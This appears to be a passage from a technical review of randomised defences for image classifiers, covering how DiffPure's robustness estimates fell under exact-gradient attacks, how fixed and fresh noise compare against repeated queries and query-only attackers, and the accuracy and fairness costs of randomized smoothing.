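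### From 70% to about 45%

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure was 70.64% accurate on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8 brightness levels. All the CIFAR-10 results below use this budget unless stated otherwise. Liu and Wei cite two later estimates, 46.84% by Lee and Kim in 2023 and 45.83% by Li and colleagues in 2025. Lee and Kim recommended attacking with PGD and EOT together, using exact gradients through the whole purification process.

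Exact gradients are hard to compute because the attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through about 100 runs of a large network. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient with the adjoint method. Checkpointing instead gives exact gradients by storing only the picture at each step and recomputing the rest when needed. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used it to attack DiffPure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, and each experiment took nine days.

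They also tested older attacks on the same defence. The table gives its accuracy with one purification per picture and with the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 purifications.

| How the attack computes gradients | One purification | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method (smaller sample of pictures) | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| BPDA, which treats purification as if it changed nothing | 80.4% | 86.1% |
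| DiffAttack, which adds a second objective | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Surrogate process with altered denoising steps | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| Exact gradients | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Accuracy with one purification ranges from 43.5% to 88.3% for the same defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does so badly. Simple filters and JPEG compression barely alter a clean picture, so BPDA can get a usable gradient by treating them as if they did nothing. Diffusion models alter even clean pictures substantially, so this approximation works poorly for them.

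Exact gradients are also easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in every earlier implementation they examined. In some, rounding probably caused the gradient calculation to use slightly different noise levels from the purification. Others averaged over too few random draws or left out some of the input's effect on the output. After these errors were corrected, a ten-step attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% when each input was purified once.

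The missing gradient mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a defence that generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the generation. Standard software skips the gradient through that guidance, so the original attack had no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues included that gradient in their attack and measured 25.78% accuracy with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

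Sceptics are therefore right about much of the original headline figure. But unlike random resizing, DiffPure has not collapsed completely. With exact gradients and averaging over 20 draws per step, it was still 43.5% accurate, while an undefended network of the same type is 0% accurate at this budget. DiffPure's remaining robustness is similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 adversarially trained network, which used no noise, had similar clean accuracy and was 45.8% accurate under 20 steps of PGD.

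### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested whether this remaining robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. They first ran ordinary 20-step attacks on four purifiers, using either one random draw per step or an average over 10 draws. GDMP differs from DiffPure by steering the reverse steps towards the input picture, and the last two rows show simpler purifiers that Liu and colleagues built.

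| Purifier | No attack | PGD, one draw per step | PGD with EOT, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% |
| GDMP | 91.80% | 53.13% | 40.97% |
| DDPM | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% |
| DDIM | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% |

Averaging over 10 draws lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points for every purifier. With 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy fell further, to 48.93% for DiffPure and 41.02% for DDPM, so the figures in the last column are still somewhat too high.

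Liu and colleagues then gave the attacker the actual noise the purifier would use on each picture. The table shows the effect on the DDPM purifier.

| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward noise | 45.41% |
| Reverse noise | 35.25% |
| All noise | 16.80% |

When the reverse steps are also random, knowing only the forward noise hardly helps an attacker, because the reverse steps remain unpredictable. The DDIM purifier, which has no reverse noise, lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that purifiers resist attacks mainly because randomness keeps the attacker from finding the best attack direction, and that they are often poor at removing perturbations.

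That conclusion is a little too strong for DDPM, which kept more than a third of its accuracy under attack when the attacker knew everything. The difference between 47.27% and 16.80%, about 30 points, is an estimate of the matching penny gap, which is how much the attacker loses by having to act before the noise is drawn. The estimate is far larger than for the mixtures of networks discussed earlier, but part of it may reflect weaknesses in the attack on unknown noise. Using the stronger attack's figure of 41.02% reduces it to 24 points, although a stronger attack on known noise might widen it again.

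Liu and colleagues offer further evidence that no single perturbation works well against every draw of the noise. They computed one perturbation from the gradient averaged over 128 sets of noise known to the attacker. It raised the classifier's loss much less than a perturbation aimed at a single known set. The attack took only one step, so a longer one might have found a perturbation that worked on most of the sets. They also tested only 128 pictures and measured loss rather than misclassifications.

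Adding more randomness helps only modestly. An extra source of reverse noise raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 56.0% to 59.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.3% to 85.3%. For EDM, a newer diffusion model, removing all the reverse noise lowered accuracy under attack only from 62.5% to 60.5%. The attacker still did not know the forward noise, which seems to have provided most of the protection.

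Improving the diffusion model helped more. Liu and colleagues trained DiffPure's model to remove adversarial perturbations as well as noise, which raised its accuracy under attack to 62.1% without lowering its clean accuracy. This training also made purifiers more accurate when the attacker knew all the noise, so part of the improvement did not depend on the noise being unpredictable.

### What purification does to a picture

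Liu and Wei looked for the source of the robustness that remains when the noise is fixed. They found that purification moves attacked pictures further from the clean ones on average, which contradicts a common explanation that it brings them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean picture rose from 1.1 before purification to 3.6 afterwards. It also rose when the perturbation was random, so the attacker had not engineered the increase.

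They then took 50 pictures and purified 50 randomly perturbed versions of each with 50 different sets of noise. Before purification, the versions of a picture lay at an average distance of 1.004 from their centre. Purifying them all with the same noise reduced this distance to 0.241. Purifying one picture with different sets of noise produced outputs at an average distance of 3.282 from their centre.

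When the noise is fixed, the purifier maps similar pictures to almost the same output, though that output depends on the noise. Liu and Wei argue that this compression protects the classifier. If the purifier shrinks differences between pictures to a quarter of their size, an attacker's perturbation is only a quarter as large when it reaches the classifier.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* describes something similar, finding that purification rarely restores the original picture and more often smooths perturbations into consistent directions.

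Liu and Wei tested the idea by fixing all the noise and using the same noise in the attack and the test. As mentioned earlier, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They repeated the experiment at different noise levels and with a purifier that skips the forward noise and runs only the reverse steps. The compression rate in the table is the length of a random perturbation after purification divided by its length before.

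| Noise level | DDPM: compression rate | DDPM: accuracy under attack | Reverse only: compression rate | Reverse only: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 200 | 0.187 | 39.5% | 0.174 | 46.5% |
| 300 | 0.185 | 40.2% | 0.200 | 42.6% |

Accuracy rises as the compression rate falls, and both purifiers follow roughly the same curve. The best result, 46.5%, involves no unpredictability, yet it is about as high as the corrected estimates for the original DiffPure. That figure may be too high, because gradients can become unreliable over so many steps, as Liu and Wei suspect they do at level 300.

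The average compression rate predicts robustness well across these settings, but it explains less than the table suggests, because attackers do not choose random directions. At noise level 100, the DDPM purifier shrank random perturbations to 23% of their length. It shrank PGD perturbations only to 80% when the attack failed, and to 99% when it succeeded. Liu and Wei also found that the purifier stretched pictures in about 1.3% of directions, or roughly 40 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, and an attacker needs only a few of these.

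Perturbations can also grow during purification. *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* (2026) follows a clean picture and its attacked version through the reverse steps with the same noise. The difference between them grew in the early steps, then partly shrank near the end. Perturbations inserted early in the reverse process tended to change the final picture more than those inserted later. Damping the early steps involved a trade-off between recovering attacked pictures and preserving clean ones.

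This pattern may not hold for all diffusion models. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) inserted disturbances of equal path cost at different stages in three image models. One model was always most sensitive at the start, but in the other two, the most sensitive stage depended on whether the disturbance was coarse or fine.

### Why the fixed-noise results disagree

Lucas and colleagues also fixed the noise in DiffPure, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. DiffPure was 67% accurate under attack with one seed for every query, 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and 88% in its original random form. Three seeds were enough to match the random version. Since 67% is about three-quarters of 88%, they attribute most of the robustness to the denoising rather than to the randomness.

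The table sets the three experiments side by side.

| | Liu and colleagues | Liu and Wei | Lucas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fixed or known | Forward and reverse | Forward and reverse | Described as the initial noise only |
| Attack | 20 steps of 2 brightness levels | 40 steps of about a quarter of a level | Adaptive PGD from AutoAttack |
| Accuracy, unpredictable noise | 47.3% with EOT | 71.9%, or 59.3% with EOT | 88% |
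| Accuracy, fixed or known noise | 16.8% | 23.7% | 67% |

The main difference is the strength of the attacks. DiffPure's clean accuracy is about 89%, so the attack by Lucas and colleagues caused almost no loss of accuracy in the random version. Du and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 88.3%, when they used the adjoint method, which suggests that the attack failed because of poor gradients. If the attack was also too weak against the fixed version, 67% is too high an estimate of the robustness that comes from denoising.

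The result for two seeds is especially doubtful. An attacker who knew both could compute the exact average gradient over the two and look for a perturbation that worked on both. The jump from 67% to 83% may therefore show only that alternating seeds disrupted the attack.

Lucas and colleagues also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although its reverse process is usually random too. If resetting the seed did not fix the reverse noise, their fixed version was still partly unpredictable. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, revealing only the forward noise to the attacker lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Lucas and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for this test, which makes a direct comparison harder still.

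The gap between 16.8% and 23.7% is easier to explain. Both studies used DDPM purifiers and fixed all the noise, but with different classifiers and attacks. Liu and Wei's attack took such small steps that it could move a pixel value by only about 11 levels in total, so it could do little to change direction within the 8-level budget. Their attack with EOT was also weaker than others, leaving accuracy at 59.3%, compared with 47.3% under Liu and colleagues' attack. The true accuracy with known noise is therefore probably closer to 17%, and could be lower.

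Liu and Wei treat the accuracy lost when the noise is fixed as a failure of earlier attacks, because an attack with EOT does not target the particular noise used in the test. But an attacker who cannot know the noise cannot target it, and adversarial risk for a randomised classifier accounts for this. The loss is a measurement error only to the extent that a better attack could cause it without knowing the noise.

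### Averaging over many purifications

Fixing the noise in a single purification removes unpredictability, but it also leaves the label dependent on one arbitrary draw. In smoothing experiments, Lucas and colleagues found that fixed noise did as well as fresh noise once the vote used about five copies. Purifiers that average many draws are therefore a better test of whether the protection needs unpredictability.

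Kassis and colleagues argue that a test with one purification is too noisy to be reliable, and propose a majority vote over several instead. After an attack with corrected gradients, DiffPure labelled 17.19% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in all 10 purifications, while the majority vote was right on 39.45%. For GDMP, the figures were 7.03% and 16.80%. Kassis and colleagues describe the gain as partial but meaningful.

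The gain comes partly from comparing the vote with being right on all 10 purifications. That is much harder than being right on one, and is the relevant standard only if an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. The gain does not show that a vote is more accurate than a single purification.

Du and colleagues compared one purification with an average over 50 on the same attacked pictures. The table includes an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5.

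| Purifier and attack | One purification | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, ℓ2 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| DDPM, ℓ2 | 64.71% | 68.23% |
| DiffPure, ℓ∞ | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DDPM, ℓ∞ | 41.56% | 35.48% |

Averaging helped against the ℓ2 attack but did slight harm against the ℓ∞ one, which allows perturbations up to about 1.7 long. It also raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from about 89% to 93%. Averaging tends to make answers that are mostly right or mostly wrong reliably so. The averaged system is therefore better on clean and lightly attacked pictures but loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger. The single-draw system's accuracy declines more gradually, partly because it starts lower.

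The DDPM result also helps to separate the effect of unpredictability from that of averaging. A system that averages 50 purifications gives nearly the same answer every time, so the attacker faces little uncertainty. It was still 35.48% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 16.8% and 23.7% for a single known draw. Averaging many draws may therefore recover most of the accuracy that a purifier loses when its single draw is known.

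This comparison uses studies with different models, and Du and colleagues' attacker did not know which 50 draws the system would use. A decisive test would be to fix 50 sets of noise, reveal them all to the attacker, and attack the average output with exact gradients. Averaging would explain most of the robustness if accuracy stayed near 35%, but if accuracy fell to around 17%, the robustness would depend on the attacker not knowing the noise.

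Neither averaging nor unpredictability is enough without a good denoiser. Du and colleagues replaced the DDPM model trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on pictures of food. With one purification, accuracy under attack fell from 41.6% to 13.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 71.4%. They also attacked an older purifier, an energy-based model that adds fresh noise at each of 1,500 steps. Despite this randomness, it was much less robust than DiffPure. Its accuracy appeared to be 49.8% under BPDA but was only 6.1% under exact gradients.

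Even a vote with a good denoiser protects mainly against perturbations that are small in the usual norms. An attack by Kassis and colleagues makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity rather than by ℓ∞ or ℓ2. It reduced the accuracy of DiffPure's majority vote over 128 purifications to about 3% on CIFAR-10. This figure does not contradict the 35 to 42% found with averaging under ℓ∞ attacks, because the attack has no fixed ε. The added noise masks smooth changes less effectively because they affect many neighbouring pixels in the same way.

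## Which failures count and what the attacker knows

A randomised classifier that labels an attacked picture correctly on 95% of its draws is 95% accurate on that picture. That kind of accuracy may be good enough for a spam filter, where the aim is to limit the share of spam that gets through. It is less reassuring for a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face, because a thief who gets several tries needs only one to succeed.

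Adversarial risk is an average, so it suits the spam filter. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues chose it because they were interested in long-run performance, which they contrast with the case of an attacker who makes many attempts and needs only one error. The dispute about randomness comes partly from this choice of measure and partly from what researchers assume the attacker knows.

### One success in many tries

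Lucas and colleagues study an attacker who submits the same input again and again. They call the resulting weakness the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a classifier draws fresh noise for every query and is right with probability p each time, the draws are independent, so the probability that it is right on all N tries is

p^N

If a randomised classifier labels an input correctly with probability p = 0.95 on each independent try, it labels the input correctly on all N = 20 tries about 36% of the time. The attacker therefore gets at least one error about 64% of the time, without computing a gradient or changing the input between tries.

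If the defender fixes the noise in advance, the same input always gets the same answer. A randomly chosen seed gives the right answer with probability 0.95, and if it does, all 20 tries give the right answer. Fixing the noise therefore raises the chance that all 20 answers are right from 36% to 95%.

That comparison is an average over seeds, but Lucas and colleagues write the inequality as if it held for every input. For 5% of seeds, the fixed classifier gets this input wrong every time, while the random one still has a 36% chance of classifying it correctly on all 20 tries.

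The table compares an exact majority vote with a single noisy copy for a two-class problem, depending on the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly after the attack.

| Copies labelled correctly | Exact vote | One fresh copy, average accuracy | One fresh copy, right 20 times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 36% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | less than 0.01% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | almost 0% |

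The randomised classifier has higher average accuracy than the vote in the last row, where most copies are wrong. But if the attacker needs only one error, the randomised classifier is never noticeably better than the vote.

Repeated tries also reduce the advantage that randomisation gives the defender in matching pennies. If no perturbation fools both models in an even mixture, an attack that fools one of them works half the time on a single try, but at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Repetition weakens diffusion purification in a similar way. With DiffPure, only 17% of attacked images were classified correctly on all 10 draws.

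### Repeating a vote

Voting makes each answer more reliable but does not remove the problem. Suppose the base classifier labels 60% of noisy copies correctly and the defender takes a vote of 100 fresh copies. The vote fails about 2.7% of the time, counting ties as failures. Over 20 tries, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.027)^20 ≈ 42%

This can happen inside the certified radius. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.51 could lower p to 0.6, although the certificate extends to 0.64. The attacker exploits sampling error, which the certificate doesn't cover because it applies to the exact vote.

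With 1,000 copies, the vote on this input fails only about once in ten billion tries. But it would still fail about 11% of the time on an input where only 52% of the copies are right. A larger vote narrows the range of inputs that repeated tries can exploit, but an attacker with a large enough budget can try to push other inputs into that range.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They used a network trained on noise to classify 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, then divided the results into groups and treated each group as one vote. From these votes they calculated how often every vote would be right as the number of tries grew. The random version's accuracy kept falling, while the fixed version's stayed level. The random version did worse at every vote size they tested, including 100. They had not adversarially perturbed the pictures, so the decline came from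 close votes on ordinary images.

Abstaining on close votes prevents most of these errors. Under Cohen and colleagues' rule with α at 0.1%, a class in a two-class problem needs at least 67 of 100 votes to be returned. In the 60% example, the procedure returns the wrong label less than once in ten million queries, so an attacker gains almost nothing from 20 tries. But it abstains about 91% of the time. Abstaining this often is acceptable if a person can check the difficult cases, but it counts as a failure if the attacker only wants to stop the system from working.

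Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, points out that a classifier that abstains near its decision boundary reveals where the boundary is. An attacker who does not know the classifier can use the abstentions to find the boundary by binary search.

### Why fixed answers can be exploited too

A classifier with fixed noise repeats an error every time it receives the same input. Suppose a perturbation causes an error for 5% of noise draws, and an attacker submits it 1,000 times. If the classifier draws fresh noise each time, it makes about 50 errors. If the noise is fixed, it makes 1,000 errors for 5% of seeds and none for the rest, so the average is still 50. Fixing the noise protects against an attacker who needs only one success, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it without limit.

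*ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying a classifier by querying it, makes this trade-off. It derives its random choices from a fixed seed for each input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new, but any input it misclassifies stays misclassified. The paper describes this as arguably preferable to answers that keep changing.

If the noise depends on the exact picture, an attacker can also get a new draw by changing one unimportant pixel by one brightness level. The chance of surviving N tries is then p^N again. The table gives this chance for 20 tries, assuming p is 0.95 for every version of the picture.

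| Source of the noise | Same picture 20 times | 20 slightly different versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for each query | 36% | 36% |
| Drawn from a secret seed and the exact picture | 95% | 36% |
| Same noise for every picture | 95% | anywhere from 0% to 95% |

The last entry depends on whether the versions fail together. If the base classifier's errors form large regions, a seed that gives the right answer on one version will probably do so on nearly all of them, and trying more versions gains the attacker little. If the errors are small and scattered, each version gives the attacker an almost independent chance of an error. Lucas and colleagues' comparison leaves out attackers willing to make small changes, so it overstates the advantage of fixed noise against them.

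Limits on the number of tries help both kinds of classifier. With p = 0.95, an attacker should expect 19 failures before the first success. If every failure risks a blocked account, the attack is worthwhile only when one success is worth more than 19 such risks. Lucas and colleagues have the opposite situation in mind, where queries are safe and take little effort, and the reward is high.

A defender can also look for suspicious queries. Exact repeats are easy to recognise, and a system that stores its answers can return the stored answer. Near-repeats are harder to recognise, but a detection system called Blacklight looks for them by comparing fingerprints of recent queries and raising an alarm when too many match. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that evades Blacklight by adding randomness to its own queries so that their fingerprints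 differ.

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) define attacks as a game in which the attacker may submit only one altered version of each picture, so the nag factor cannot arise. They regard resubmission as a trivial way to raise the success rate, and they score the attacker by the share of submissions that work.

### Attackers who can only send queries

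Many deployed systems do not reveal their weights, so an attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Some systems return a score for every class, and others return only a label. With scores, the attacker can search without gradients, as described earlier.

Fresh noise hinders this search. Suppose the score changes at a constant rate near the image, with gradient g. The attacker compares the score at x with the score after a step of size μ in a random direction u, while the defender adds noise of size ν to both queries. The attacker sees a difference of

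μ g·u + ν g·(v₁ − v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's two draws. If ν equals μ, the observed difference has the wrong sign about 30% of the time. If ν is ten times μ, it has the wrong sign 48% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Averaging 100 answers at each point brings the error back to 30%.

An attacker with access to the gradients does not have this difficulty here, because a function with a constant slope has the same gradient at every noisy copy of the input. Noise can therefore make a query-only attacker's work much harder without protecting against a white-box attacker.

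Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove limits on such attacks that depend on the same ratio, ν/μ. The attacker can reduce the ratio by increasing the step size, μ. When ν and μ were both 0.01, one attack on CIFAR-10 almost never failed. But larger steps make the attacker's estimates rougher. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to between 23% and 26%.

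Noise helped even when the network was already robust. When Qin and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rate of Square Attack fell from 50% to 27%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.4%. They let the attacker average up to 10 answers per step, with at most 10,000 queries in the main tests. On ImageNet, two gradient-estimation methods did worse with averaging when the total number of queries was fixed, because averaging left them fewer steps.

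*Random Logit Scaling* retested several of these defences in 2026. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 as it averaged more answers per step. Without a defence, it succeeded on every picture.

| Defence | 1 answer | 10 answers | 25 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise on the input | 57% | 83% | 97% | 84% |
| Noise on the output scores | 57% | 70% | 87% | 84% |
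| Random scaling of the output scores | 40% | 55% | 62% | 74% |

The last two columns use a different sample of pictures. Success against the first two defences probably falls at 100 answers because the query limit leaves the attack too few steps.

The rise in the table overstates the effect of averaging, because the attacks in the second column could also use ten times as many queries as those in the first. In two other tests, an attacker who used up to 10,000 queries against input noise without averaging succeeded 86% and 90% of the time, at least as often as one who averaged 10 answers. The figures are also rough. With 1,000 queries and no averaging, the success rate was 76% in one of those tests, compared with 57% in the table. Either way, input noise stopped a fair share of the attacks with few queries, but very few of the best-prepared ones.

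Randomness may not be necessary even here. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) adjust the returned scores by a fixed rule that keeps the predicted label the same but misdirects a search that follows the scores. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of images against this defence, 81% against input noise and 99% against an undefended network.

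The method hides information about the decision boundary but does not move it, so it does not make the classifier robust to an attacker who has the weights. It also distorts the scores more than noise does. Javeri and colleagues tried two attacks adapted to other defences, but these succeeded 24% and 30% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 34% for the ordinary attack, so neither was a stronger test. An older deterministic defence of this type seemed effective until *Random Logit Scaling* introduced an attack that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck, which raised the success rate from 46% to 81%.

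When the classifier returns only labels, defences that change the scores but not the label have no effect. Randomising the labels themselves can hinder an attack. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, studied HopSkipJump, an attack that finds the decision boundary by binary search and then follows it towards the original image. One wrong label can send the binary search to the wrong place. On handwritten digits, randomly changing one returned label in 20 made the attack's typical perturbation almost four times as large.

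Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' own attack estimates how noisy the answers are and sends more queries where they are needed. It found perturbations as small as those for the deterministic network, even when the network dropped units at random, added Gaussian noise or cropped and resized the picture. They conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness. However, the attack sometimes needed a million queries against very noisy classifiers.

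Their conclusion also depends on the measure. They reject accuracy under attack for comparing noise levels, and instead measure the distance to the point where the correct label and the wrong one are equally likely. That point is on the boundary of the majority vote, so their results cannot show a gain in average accuracy from a single random draw. Adding these kinds of noise to an existing network barely moved the boundary, which is evidence against the idea that averaging automatically helps, as well as against a benefit from unpredictability.

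For query-only attackers, then, the evidence favours the view that unpredictability protects, but mainly by making attacks more expensive.

### Attackers who know the model but not the noise

Sharad and colleagues also tested a middle case, an attacker who knows the original network but not that a defence has been added. Their defence, which changes each pixel at random and then reduces the number of colours, did better against these attackers than colour reduction alone. Random resizing also first looked strong in this kind of test. The test favours the sceptics' explanation, because the attacker designs the perturbation for a different model from the one that classifies the image.

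Attackers who knew the whole defence and averaged over its randomness defeated all three randomised defences in the study. But increasing the randomness forced them to use more steps or larger perturbations. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this could be enough protection where an attacker must act in real time or can make only very small changes.

At this level, the benefit of fresh noise is the matching penny gap. The earlier estimates suggest that robustness comes mainly from averaging when a smoothed classifier votes over five or more noisy copies, and mainly from unpredictability when a diffusion model purifies each picture once. The diffusion result depends on using average error as the measure and on the attacks on unknown noise having been strong enough.

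### Attackers who know the seed

An attacker who has the model and its fixed noise can run an exact copy of the defence, test perturbations privately and submit only one that works. Any remaining robustness must come from averaging, a denoiser or the network itself.

A fixed, secret seed falls between these cases. The attacker cannot compute the exact answer in advance, and repeating the same picture achieves nothing. But the secret protects less as the attacker collects answers, because they all come from the same classifier. Binary search works again, and a perturbation that succeeds once will keep succeeding. The defender can change the seed from time to time, which cancels old successes but gives the attacker another chance with a new random draw.

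Fresh noise must also be unpredictable to the attacker. Computers usually produce it with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting value, or seed, into a sequence of numbers. Dahiya and colleagues note that anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate the numbers that follow. Common machine-learning software uses generators built for speed. The one in PyTorch, a widely used library, is based on a cipher deliberately weakened to make it faster. An attacker who sees only the model's output labels probably learns little about the state, so a leaked or default seed is the more likely danger. A defence that relies on unpredictable noise should still use a generator designed for cryptography.

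If the attacker can predict the noise, drawing new noise each time becomes a disadvantage, because the attacker can wait for a draw on which a perturbation works and submit the picture only then. This has the same effect as repeated tries, without the failed attempts that might expose the attacker.

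## What smoothing costs

Smoothing makes a classifier slower and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and some classes lose far more accuracy than others. A defender could instead use a deterministic network that is either trained on attacks or built so that its scores change slowly as the input changes. Such a network needs only one pass per input. Smoothing is worthwhile only if it adds enough robustness over these alternatives to make up for its drawbacks.

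### Accuracy and the noise level

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the picture. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10, using networks trained with the same noise as in the vote. The average certified radius in the table counts misclassified pictures as zero. The approximate accuracy in the second column is that average divided by the average radius for correctly classified pictures.

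| Noise level σ | Overall accuracy | Worst class | Best class | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 82% | 68% | 93% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 55% | 89% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 42% | 82% | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 47% | 21% | 73% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 10% | 61% | 0.44 |
| 2.0 | 27% | 5% | 53% | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 18% | 1% | 41% | 0.32 |

Among correctly labelled pictures, the average radius grows with σ, from 0.34 to 1.80. But the number of these pictures falls so quickly that the average radius over all pictures peaks at a σ between about 0.5 and 1.0 and then declines.

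Recent ImageNet figures are little better than the early ones. In a 2026 test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, a smoothed network with σ = 0.5 gave a correct label, certified to a radius of 0.14, for 56% of pictures. The 2019 network described earlier labelled 57% of clean pictures correctly at the same noise level. An undefended network that Mohapatra and colleagues tested was 78% accurate on the median ImageNet class. Light noise can reduce accuracy much less, as in most of the trajectory forecasts.

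Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, give one reason for the accuracy loss by proving that beyond a certain noise level, a network trained on noisy pictures may be unable to label even its clean training pictures correctly. In a simple case, three equally common inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0 and class B at −1 and +1. When σ is above 0.85, a noisy input that lands at 0 is more likely to have come from a B input than from the A input. The best label at 0 is then B, so the network gets the clean A input wrong.

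### Why small class regions shrink

Suppose one class occupies a ball in input space and another class fills the space around it. If the boundary were flat, half of the noisy copies of a point on it would land on each side. Because the ball's surface is curved, fewer than half land inside. Smoothing therefore assigns the point to the surrounding class by majority vote, which shrinks the region classified as the first class.

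With enough noise, the smoothed classifier no longer assigns any point to the ball's class. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of about σ√d, and once that exceeds the ball's radius, most noisy copies of even the centre fall outside the ball. The table shows the noise level at which this happens for a ball of radius 1.

| Number of input values | Noise level σ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 |
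| 3 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.14 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 picture) | 0.018 |

For a CIFAR-10 picture and σ = 0.25, the noise typically has length 13.9. If a classifier assigns the correct label inside a ball of radius 13 and a single wrong label outside it, then without smoothing no perturbation shorter than 13 can change the label at the centre. That radius is far larger than the perturbations these defences are designed to resist. With smoothing, only about one noisy copy of the centre in a million stays inside the ball, so the vote returns the wrong label, with close to the largest certified radius that sampling can support.

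Real class regions must have a different shape, or smoothing would hardly ever work. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that if a class region lies within the range of the training pictures, nothing in it can be certified once σ reaches 0.71. They still certified many pictures at σ = 1.0 with their own networks, so the networks' class regions must extend well outside the range of valid pictures.

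A cone is a more realistic shape, since it comes to a point at one end but never closes at the other. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that smoothing pushes the tip of a cone back by a distance proportional to σ but never eliminates the region. For CIFAR-10, any class region that fits inside a cone whose sides are less than 83 degrees from its axis shrinks in this way when the noise is high enough. Such a cone can be very wide, since a flat boundary corresponds to 90 degrees.

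Smoothing therefore assigns some inputs from compact classes to neighbouring classes. In the CIFAR-10 tests, cats were the worst class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.0. The gap between the best and worst classes was 18 points for an undefended network, 26 points at σ = 0.12 and 52 points at σ = 1.0. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, call this a serious fairness issue and a reason to prefer smaller noise levels.

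The imbalance was far worse when the network had not been trained on noise. At σ = 0.5, at least three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero, while one class reached 98% because the network assigned nearly every noisy picture to it. This was probably due in part to the network never having learned to label noisy pictures, and not only to the shape of the class regions.

### When training on noise helps

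Training on noise enlarges compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinkage. Mohapatra and colleagues tried to strengthen this effect with more noisy copies of each picture at every training step. Going from one copy to ten raised the worst class's accuracy by 5 to 13 points, depending on σ. But with 50 copies, it fell to 0% at σ = 0.5 and 3% at σ = 1.0. They conclude that the two effects do not cancel out, and that at high noise levels the enlarged classes can crowd out the others.

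*Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) shows that noise-augmented training can also do harm. Whether it does depends on what the paper calls the interference distance, roughly the average distance between separate regions of the same class. The theory covers two classes and assumes that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it receives.

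When the regions are far apart compared with the noise, training the base classifier with noise is harmful. If each region is a ball, noisy training shrinks it once and the vote shrinks it again. Pal and Sulam prove that in this case the smoothed classifier makes more errors on clean inputs than it would if its base classifier had been trained without noise.

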